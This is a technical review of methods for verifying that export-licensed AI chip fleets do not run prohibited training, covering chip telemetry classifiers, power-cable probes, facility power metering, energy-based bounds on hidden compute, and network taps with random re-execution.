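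The alternative is to collect examples of only the work the licensee has declared and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart suggested this because they expected a classifier to be easy to fool. In their version, an inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that certain chips are running inference on a particular model, and records their power draw. The inspector then needs only the power readings, which must stay close to the recording. To fool this check, a licensee has to imitate one specific job, which is harder than just not looking like training. But the licensee has to declare every kind of work its chips do, and the verifier has to record each one.

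An alarm from a classifier means that the chip is probably training, but one from the check against declared work means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a weather simulation.

### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second. Collecting them does not slow the chip or expose weights or data. They ran 1,404 jobs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine chip models ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these jobs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest included scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

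The number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory would not have been enough by itself to identify training. In a separate test of this measure, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies heavily on changes over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. It calculates 166 quantities from 30 seconds of readings, and 400 decision trees then vote on whether the chip is training.

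The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari also fitted it to eight of nine chip models and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out, so a verifier could probably monitor a new kind of chip without fitting a new classifier.

These error rates are low for one chip but matter for a fleet. If all 100,000 chips in the worked example ran only inference, the classifier would label about 3,060 of them as training at any moment. Over a year this adds up to 1.1 million chip-days of apparent training, almost 40% of what a run at the limit needs, so a verifier can't simply add up the time that the classifier labels as training.

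Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguised training over five rounds, refitting the classifier after each round. The classifier always detected a disguise once its examples included it, and it detected disguises missing from its examples 92.2% of the time on average. That rate fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguises, which the researchers had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, so a verifier has good reason to keep its classifier secret. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because a prohibited run needs thousands of chips.

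All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with sufficient privileges on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. A licensee could also replay old readings from an inference job. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs new hardware protections, including a tamper-resistant way to read the counters and a signature on every reading.

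Monfared and colleagues propose a measurement that does not rely on the counters. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, such as multiplying two large matrices generated from a fresh random number, and times the answer. A chip busy with other work will answer late. The timing could support a licensee's claim that certain chips stood idle, but it does not show what a busy chip is doing. The puzzles use power and chip time, and Monfared and colleagues present them as a rough indicator, with no guarantee against a determined opponent.

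### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can attach its own sensor instead of relying on the chip's reports. Baker and colleagues recommend such sensors because they do not depend on security features built into the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The probe senses the changing magnetic field around the cable, so the operator can alter the reading only by changing what the chip does.

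The dataset contains 930 traces, each five seconds long and recorded at 10 million samples per second. The traces cover 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three forms of training, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A training step has a forward pass through the data, a backward pass that calculates the changes to the weights, and an optimiser update that applies them. Inference has only the forward pass. The optimiser update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip draws less current during the update and the trace shows a brief dip.

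The classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be enough. However, the traces were simpler than those from a working data centre. Each contained a single uninterrupted job, every training trace included at least one complete update, and the inference jobs only processed text in bulk, without generating answers.

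Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They fitted the classifier to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the other 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised the lower rate to at least 98%, but they designed this rule after finding the weakness. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the models for which they report this figure.

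Licensees may object to the probe, because other researchers have used similar signals to recover parts of a model's design and even its weights. Every chip would take Shavit's snapshots, but a licensee could see which chips had probes on their cables and run prohibited training on the others. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fit probes to every chip or move them around unpredictably.

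### Testing the check against declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports what may be the first test of using an outside probe to check a chip's work against what was declared. The experiment used one H200, a similar current probe and a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle.

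The check divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the reference windows at random values. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they score higher. Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work, then set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows in a separate set of declared recordings exceeded. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

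On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. Four were excluded because the recording cut them short. The check found the other 188, typically 3 seconds after the first training step, though Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every other group of disguised training, although Kimpson measured this on recordings from the development stage. The disguises were not adapted to this particular check, whereas a covert adversary's would be.

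There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It generated answers for less than half an hour with no false alarms, but a test that short is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading. The margin was also thin, because the hidden run closest to declared work scored as low as 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629.

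The check responded to undeclared work of any kind. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The check suits a licensee that serves a few models of its own, but a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like would have to declare and record a vast number of programs.

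A classifier does not need those declarations, but it may not work outside the laboratory that built it. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published traces and applied it to the new recordings. The version fitted without disguised examples missed one of the hidden runs completely. The version fitted with them found that run but also labelled all the declared prompt reading as training. These errors occurred even though both laboratories used the same type of chip and the same kind of probe. Differences in measurement may explain part of them, since Kimpson's processing also gave lower accuracy on the original traces.

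### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on its reference recordings of declared work. One part of these recordings defines what is normal, and the other sets the alarm threshold. If a declared kind of work is missing from both parts, the check raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, and the verifier will soon notice it.

The monitor fails silently if the recordings used to set its threshold include an activity that is missing from the recordings that define normal work. Suppose an inspector forgets idle time in the normal recordings but includes it in the threshold recordings. Idle windows then get very high scores, and the threshold rises until only 5% of the threshold recordings exceed it. Hidden training now scores below the threshold too, so the monitor raises no alarm during either declared work or training. A licensee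 could cause the same failure deliberately by training while the inspector records.

The verifier can test for this by running a job it knows is training and checking whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson tried this with ordinary, undisguised training.

| Reference | Alarms on declared work | Hidden training | Known training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes found | 100% flagged |
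| Idle time only in the threshold part | None | All 188 episodes missed | 0.17% flagged, so the test exposes the failure |
| A little training in the threshold part | No increase | Run closest to declared work missed | At least 99.66% flagged, so the test does not expose the failure |

In the last case, the threshold has risen only part of the way. Ordinary training is so unlike declared work that it still scores above the threshold, but a hidden run that resembles declared work scores below it, so the monitor passes a test with ordinary training and misses the violation. The result also depends on which kind of training the verifier tests with. When a little full fine-tuning got into the recordings that define normal work, the monitor missed full fine-tuning but still flagged a lighter form that changes fewer weights. A verifier that tested only with the lighter form would not have noticed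 the problem.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording so that the licensee cannot train during it, and use test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as a hidden run might. To prepare such jobs, the verifier must anticipate how the licensee would hide training. The check was meant to make this unnecessary, and the verifier can fit it without such jobs, but needs them to test the monitor reliably. Recordings should also span several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the answer generation recorded on other days.

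### Alarms across a fleet

One alarm in 8.8 hours seems rare, but a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour,

or about 270,000 a day. Inspectors could not investigate them individually. The estimate is also very uncertain, because it rests on a single alarm from an idle chip. If every chip were generating answers and the true rate were at Kimpson's upper bound of 6.3 an hour, there would be 630,000 alarms an hour.

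A training run at the limit occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the verifier doesn't need to catch a few seconds of training on one chip and can wait for alarms that persist. Kimpson's results suggest that idle chips give false alarms at most about 0.1% of the time. If a compliant fleet had the same rate, about 100 of its chips would be giving false alarms at any moment. A year-long training run would add almost 7,900 more alarms if the check detected it as reliably as it did in the experiment.

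The persistence of alarms also helps inspectors identify chips used for training. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a compliant chip has about an 11% chance (1 − e^(−1/8.8)) of at least one false alarm in a given hour. Suppose inspectors investigate only chips with alarms in at least 12 of the day's 24 hours. If false alarms are independent, a compliant chip has about a 1.8 in a million chance of meeting this condition on a given day, and a chip that trained all day would easily meet it. Across the fleet, inspectors would investigate about one compliant chip every five or six days.

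However, the errors may not be independent. An update to the software that answers customers could change the current drawn by every chip at once and set off alarms across the fleet for days. The verifier would then have to record a new reference, which would give the licensee another chance to corrupt it. Similarly, a disguise that consistently hides training from the check on one chip will probably hide it on 7,900 identical chips, and combining their readings will not reveal it.

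### One meter for a whole data centre

A verifier could meter the power supply to a building or a hall instead of fitting 100,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in simulation, because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange updates, roughly once a second. Power falls by about 30% during each exchange, so the total rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference serves many requests that start and finish at different times, so its power use usually has no common rhythm.

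The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips slow down or network links become congested. The method therefore divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong line that moves only gradually. It scores every possible path through the frames as

V = [Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|] ÷ N.

Here k_j is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that band's power relative to the frame's median. N is the number of frames, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty for each band the path moves between frames. The method reports training if the best path scores above a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference traces exceed.

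The test detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency was less reliable, and its detection rate fell from 98% to 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over one second, the high and low phases largely cancelled out and detection fell to 32%.

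Kimpson and colleagues also tried disguised runs in 46 settings, and the method detected at least 95% of them in 43. In a further test, the strongest disguise they found reduced detection to 27% of five-minute windows. They then combined the windows over a day by multiplying a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p) for each window, where p is the share of simulated inference windows that score at least as high. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 reduces the total by about 30%, while one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would trigger it. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run, the method detected 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour and 87% within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched, because their running totals did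 not build up over time.

In experiments with a model of 30 million weights, disguising training this way increased the computation needed to reach the same quality by 93%. If the same increase applied at the limit, a licensee would need about 5.6 million chip-days, or 15% of the example fleet's year, to match the model produced by an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP. The extra chip use would make the training harder to hide in the accounts.

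The main test assumed that the dominant run accounted for 90% of the AI load behind the meter. If the whole example fleet shared one meter, a year-long run on 7,900 chips would account for only about 8% of that load, so the verifier would want a meter for each hall or row. Some data centres may install batteries or similar equipment to smooth their load for the grid. The verifier would then have to place its meter between this equipment and the chips.

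False alarms are a greater concern for compliant licensees. Kimpson and colleagues tested classifiers on five simulated loads that had a training-like rhythm but did not train a model. The classifiers labelled each load as training in at least 97% of cases. One load was the normal cycling of a chip's power controller, and another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. The false alarms would last as long as the load did, so waiting longer would not remove them. Reinforcement learning may instead be mistaken for inference, because its chips spend much of their time generating text.

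If the rules prohibit only training runs above a compute limit, a licensee could lawfully fine-tune models every week and trigger a training detector each time. The verifier would therefore also have to work out which chips belong to which run and how much computation each run has used. Energy readings give only a loose bound on that computation.

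## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

A power meter can bound the amount of computation because a chip uses energy for every operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint that Kimpson and colleagues released in October 2026 and revised in November, derives a formula for the hidden-compute bound β. They estimate β from measurements on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Most of their estimates are far too large to rule out a prohibited run on the example fleet.

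### Why one reading fits many amounts of computation

The formula starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = r × F + P₀.

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws whether or not it computes. The meter measures only the total power, P. If it reads 300 watts and the overhead is 60 watts, the other 240 watts could power 120 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 240 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

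The energy an operation takes varies because a chip computes by charging and discharging the capacitances of its circuits. This energy grows with the capacitance and with the square of the supply voltage. Shorter number formats take less energy because they use less circuitry per operation. The energy also depends on the data, because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip, and multiplying zeros flips very few. Clock speed has no direct effect on r, but a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which does affect it.

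Kimpson and colleagues measured the variation by running matrix multiplications on one A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The combination that used the least energy took 0.786 picojoules per operation, and the one that used the most took 19.5, about 25 times as much. Changing only the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, changing only the data by 1.88, and fetching the data from more distant memory by 1.04. They could not fix the clock speed on their computing platform, so they estimated the effect of voltage from device physics, at a factor of about 1.5.

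Other laboratories have also found that a GPU's power draw depends on the data it processes. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports differences of up to 67% in an A100's power draw when only the values in the matrices changed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this result alongside a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, who found differences of almost 40% and repeated some of their experiments on an H100.

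### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The derivation of β makes two assumptions about what the verifier knows: the licensee cannot falsify the meter reading, and the declared work really ran. The licensee otherwise controls the data, the formats and the clock. The formula uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared operations as a share of the chip's peak capacity | Between 0 and 1 |
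| r_hi, r_lo | Most and least energy a declared operation can cost | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Least energy a hidden operation can add | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead | 41.2 watts |
| F_max | Peak speed in the declared number format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | Peak speed in the format of the hidden work, divided by F_max | 2 |

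Suppose the chip performs C_dec declared operations over a period of T seconds. An honest licensee could use as much as r_hi × C_dec plus the highest possible overhead, so the verifier has no reason to object to any total up to that amount. But the declared work might have cost only r_lo per operation, and the overhead might have been at its lowest. The energy that the reading leaves unexplained is therefore as much as

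(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔP₀ × T.

Dividing this by r_cov gives the largest number of hidden operations it could have paid for. Dividing again by the chip's peak capacity over the period, F_max × T, turns that number into a share of capacity. This is the energy limit:

s × h + b, with s = (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov and b = ΔP₀ ÷ (r_cov × F_max).

T cancels out, so a year of readings leaves the same share of capacity unexplained as ten seconds of readings. Random noise in the meter averages out over a long period, but uncertainty about the energy used per operation and about the overhead does not.

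Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work that uses a share h of the peak capacity takes at least that share of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, it can fit γ times as many operations into this time. The capacity limit is therefore (1 − h) × γ. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ].

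Plotted against h, β looks like a tent. It rises at first because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work used. It then falls because less machine time is left. The peak is where the two limits are equal:

h* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ).

At full declared use, h = 1 and β = 0. The verifier then doesn't need to estimate the energy per operation, because confirmed work has taken up all the machine's time. The capacity limit thus expresses Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting as a formula.

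### What the A100 measurements give

The values in the table come from three experiments. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm the format of the declared work, so r_hi and r_lo come from 16-bit floating-point operations alone. They measured the overhead during 25 idle periods. It ranged from 62.9 watts when the chip was cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and they widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error. To find r_cov, they added increasing amounts of extra work to a fixed amount of declared work and measured how fast the energy rose. An extra operation used 0.53 picojoules with 8-bit integers and 0.77 with 16-bit numbers. The bound uses the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76.

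With these values, s is about 2.14 and b about 0.26. The worst case is

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16,

at a declared use of 42%. A value above 1 is possible because β counts the hidden work in 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that define its capacity.

| Declared use (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
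| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case may overstate the problem. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible in any real schedule. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, the worst case falls to 0.91.

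They therefore also looked for a lower bound, by constructing schedules that contained undeclared work and testing whether the total energy was still consistent with the declared work. The most undeclared work that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a declared use of 21.6%. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of use. The true worst case for the A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 when the verifier has only a meter and knows the declared format. Even 0.41 is large, so cautious assumptions alone don't explain the meter's weakness.

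### What additional information is worth

The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work. If it re-executes the work on its own chips and measures the energy, it no longer has to allow for the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between its hardware and the licensee's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which reduces the worst-case β to 0.34. Measurements on three other A100s were within 2–3% of the original, which would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier and licensee used chips from different manufacturers and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

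Re-execution achieves this only if the verifier knows the clock speed the licensee used. Otherwise, the voltage could have been different, changing the energy by a factor of about 1.5, which leaves β at roughly 1. No method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use. The chip could sign its own clock readings, or the data centre could lock the clocks. An antenna beside the rack might also pick up the clock frequency, because circuits radiate at the frequency they switch at.

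Assuming a higher minimum energy per hidden operation reduces β further. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, as it processed real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The two versions they tried used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. If every hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules, each unexplained joule can power only a fifth as many operations, and β falls to 0.071. This is the most fragile step, since it rests on two versions of one layer and there may be useful computations that take less energy.

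The overhead estimate can also be improved by excluding the cold readings, since a chip that has been working throughout the period can't have the overhead of a cold one. This narrows the range to 31.3 watts and gives the lowest β in the main series, 0.059, of which about 0.040 still comes from the overhead. If a trusted sensor on site measured the overhead directly, only the meter error of about 8.5 watts would remain, and β would be 0.030.

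The verifier could instead assume that a hidden frontier run would use 16-bit numbers, because training a frontier model from the start with 8-bit integers is not a practical way to reach high capability. This assumption raises the energy used per hidden operation and halves γ. It reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 with re-execution. It cannot be combined with the figure of 0.071, because both replace the same estimate of energy per hidden operation.

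### Converting β to the example fleet

At full theoretical speed, the 100,000 H100-class chips in the worked example could perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 3.2×10^27 operations

in a year. Since β is a share of this peak capacity, it has to be below 0.032 to exclude a run of 10^26 FLOP, a stricter requirement than the 0.079 that assumes 40% efficiency.

| What the verifier has | β | Operations not excluded in a year | Equivalent runs at 10^26 |
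|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and declared format | 1.16 | 3.7×10^27 | 37 |
| The same, hidden work in 16-bit format | 0.66 | 2.1×10^27 | 21 |
| Re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.1×10^27 | 11 |
| The same, hidden work in 16-bit format | 0.23 | 7.3×10^26 | 7 |
| Re-execution, hidden work as costly as the Pythia layer | 0.071 | 2.2×10^26 | 2.2 |
| The same, cold-chip overhead excluded | 0.059 | 1.9×10^26 | 1.9 |
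| The same, overhead measured directly | 0.030 | 9.5×10^25 | 0.95 |

These conversions are only an illustration, because they apply measurements from single A100s to a fleet of newer chips, but they show how demanding the limit is. Even a β of 0.059 would allow enough hidden computation for almost two prohibited runs. Measuring the overhead directly would bring the total just under the limit, with almost no margin for a missing chip or help from outside hardware. If the limit were 5×10^26 FLOP, β would have to be below 0.16, so both 0.071 and 0.059 would be low enough.

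*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that a 16-bit operation on an H100-class chip uses 0.52 picojoules. At that rate, the arithmetic in a run of 10^26 operations takes 5.2×10^13 joules, or about 16 watts per chip when spread over the whole fleet and the whole year. Each chip draws roughly a kilowatt including cooling, so a meter that reads 2% too low would miss about 20 watts per chip, which is more than the arithmetic uses. An ordinary run would be easier to detect because it would use 7,900 chips at a kilowatt each, which averages 79 watts per chip across the fleet.

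### How close real fleets come to full use

The surest way to reduce β is to account for nearly all of the fleet's capacity. The capacity limit alone would rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations only if declared work took up more than 98.4% of peak capacity, or 96.8% if hidden work had to use 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers.

Real fleets are far from this. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20% of peak speed over two weeks. Nvidia's engineers consider 35–50% healthy. This measure counts only the operations the model mathematically requires, so it differs slightly from h but is close enough for a comparison. On the A100 curve, 20% gives a β of 0.69, and the healthy range lies on either side of the curve's peak, so a well-run fleet is close to the worst case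 for a power meter.

A chip can be busy and still have low utilisation. It may work on declared jobs 95% of the time but reach only 40% of its peak speed during them, because it has to wait for data. Its declared use is then 38%, and the formula treats the other 62% of its capacity as available for hidden work. If the verifier could confirm when the declared work ran, it might reduce the available share to the 5% of time that the chip was idle. The capacity limit for 8-bit work would then fall from 1.24 to 0.10. The limit would fall less if the chip could do other work while a declared job waited for data. Kimpson and colleagues expect that combining time with energy would tighten the bound, but leave this for future work.

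The verifier could also fill idle time with its own computation. It could try to occupy a chosen share of each chip by adjusting the difficulty of the timed puzzles that Monfared and colleagues propose. The licensee would have to pay for the extra power and cooling, which could be expensive for a fleet that is often idle.

### What measurements on a real cluster could change

The A100 figures alone are not enough to predict whether β would be higher or lower on newer chips. At 0.76 picojoules per operation, an unexplained 41.2 watts is enough to run an A100 at 17% of its capacity. At the assumed 0.52 picojoules, it would run an H100 at only 8%, because the newer chip has about three times the capacity. But the H100's overhead may also vary by more watts, which would raise that percentage.

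The capacity ratio γ also changes between chip generations. According to speeds listed in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), Nvidia's B200 is twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones, while its Rubin chip is more than four times as fast. If the A100 had Rubin's ratio, its worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.6. The figure of 0.059 would hardly change, because the energy limit determines most of it.

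Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter on the chip, which they could trust in their experiment. A verifier would use an external meter, which also registers cooling and power-supply losses. Including these loads would widen the overhead range and raise β. Conditions also vary more in a cluster than in a laboratory. In a separate study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheated chips and congested network links can slow a production run by tens of percent for hours. Re-execution on healthy hardware would not reproduce these slowdowns, so the verifier might have to allow for a larger difference in energy between the two runs.

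The formula uses only total energy and lets the energy per operation vary freely from moment to moment. But real chips can change their power draw only so fast, and a licensee might commit in advance to a schedule of declared work. A verifier that modelled these constraints could probably rule out more hidden computation with a detailed power trace than with total energy alone.

Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the analysis from one chip to many. A licensee decides how to distribute the declared work among chips and number formats, and different distributions leave different amounts of time and energy unexplained. The table for the example fleet simply multiplies the result for one chip by 100,000.

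The count of declared operations can also be wrong by accident. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips whose software miscounted the operations and reported 54% of peak speed, when the hardware counters showed 26%. Such an error would more than double the declared use in the formula and make the remaining capacity look much smaller than it was. About 80% of the chip time in Nvidia's review had no software report of speed. A meter cannot correct a false count, because the same energy use is consistent with many amounts of work. The verifier must therefore confirm by other means, such as re-execution, that the declared operations took place.

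## Recording all network traffic and re-running random parts

A verifier could record everything that enters or leaves the chips and re-run a random part of it to confirm that the declared work took place and that the declaration is complete. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the fullest plan for this. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, and Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes. The plan is designed for rival states that expect each other to cheat and spy. An export licence is an easier case in one respect, because the licensing government can set terms before it allows the export.

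### One request, from capture to audit

Suppose a customer sends a question to a language model that the licensee runs. The question travels by optical fibre to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. On the way, a splitter made of fused glass copies the light into a second fibre, which leads to a network tap. The tap reads all traffic between the pod and the outside, including the model's answer.

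The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends the hashes to the verifier as commitments. It cannot identify questions or answers in the stream. The licensee stores the packets. Cankaya would build the tap from fixed circuits with no software, so an attacker would have very little to exploit.

The licensee worries that the verifier's tap might secretly transmit business secrets. Another splitter gives the licensee a copy of everything the tap sends, so the licensee can compute the same hashes and compare them. The licensee's equipment also converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light's brightness or timing. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could also carry hidden data. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

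The licensee then adds an entry to a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. For example, the licensee might record that a certain sequence of hashes corresponds to the answer to request 812.

Weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including request 812's, and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed environment inside the data centre. The licensee must supply the original data and the details needed to repeat the work. The environment holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the licensee, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and none has an ordinary outside connection. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, runs the model again and compares the results. It then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether it was inference or training. If the clusters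 agree, they release a short verdict, which for a compliant request may be no more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

Re-running a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the output the licensee claims, so that a compromised chip can't copy it. A small, simple computer would then compare the two outputs.

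If every check of a false record exposes it, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a licensee that falsifies 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic is the same as for the chip samples in Shavit's scheme.

### What the commitments leave open

Because of the hashes, the licensee cannot alter or delete recorded traffic without failing a later challenge. But traffic that never reached a tap has no hash, so the verifier cannot select it for a challenge. Even flawless records from the tapped cables are therefore no evidence about a cable that bypasses the taps.

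Gaps in a working tap's output are easier to notice because the hashes should arrive continuously. The licensee might still drop some hashes before they reach the verifier. One remedy Cankaya raises is for each tap to sign a running summary of all its hashes, which would expose any missing ones.

Closing the larger gap requires a tap on every link between the chips and the outside. Cameras or guards would continuously watch the cables, the perimeter and anyone who goes near the machines, and inspectors would examine random components. Sensors would monitor for radio and sound signals. The licensee might also send data out through the power lines, so the design adds filters and deliberate electrical noise. Cankaya considers keeping such leaks below kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would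 take about 250 years, although a short secret could get out in minutes.

The licensee could also hide data inside permitted traffic, for instance by altering the choice of words in thousands of answers. The design therefore requires the verifier to be able to reproduce the outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic and the declared work. This is hard because the same cable also carries remote logins, file transfers and messages that manage the servers. Cankaya leaves open how much of this other traffic a licensee can realistically explain. Operating systems also split identical data into packets differently from run to run, so most licensees would have to store the exact stream.

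Recording and re-running traffic can still miss a hidden training run that sends nothing out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that taps on a data centre's outside links prevent the results of undeclared work from leaving, but do not directly prevent the work itself. A random sample of traffic is also not a random sample of chip time, because thousands of chips could train for a month and produce almost no outside traffic. If the licence forbids the run itself, it has been breached by then, even if the results never leave.

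Smaller monitored groups would help. A pod of 300 chips provides about 110,000 chip-days in a year, less than 4% of what a run at the example limit needs, so a prohibited run would have to span many pods, and its exchanges between pods would cross the taps. But a licensee that also trains models lawfully needs larger groups, possibly as large as the whole training cluster. The verifier could instead tap the much faster links between servers, but could probably record only random samples of that traffic.

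### Challenging the memory

A hidden run must also store its weights somewhere. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests the contents of randomly chosen positions within a deadline. If the licensee has kept secret weights in memory, some of the random data must be stored elsewhere and will take longer to fetch. Cankaya gives response times of about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds for a server's own memory, 1 to 2 microseconds for another server's memory, and at least 3 microseconds for a very fast disk.

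Repeated wipes would force a hidden run to save its progress outside the pod each time, sending it through a tap. They also interrupt lawful work. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes and filling its solid-state disks takes hours. The author knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing memory wipes. According to one commentator's reading of the results, a full wipe of a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched, mostly reserve disk capacity that a host computer cannot normally reach.

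A reader of the draft raised the more basic objection that governments and companies could together build data centres unknown to the verifier. The author agreed that this problem was very important but treated it as out of scope, and expected the solution to be more political than technical. The taps can therefore complete the activity records only for chips already in the inventory.

### Why re-running gives slightly different numbers

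Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. An AI chip performs many additions in parallel, and their order depends on the hardware, the software version and how many requests the chip handles together (the batch size).

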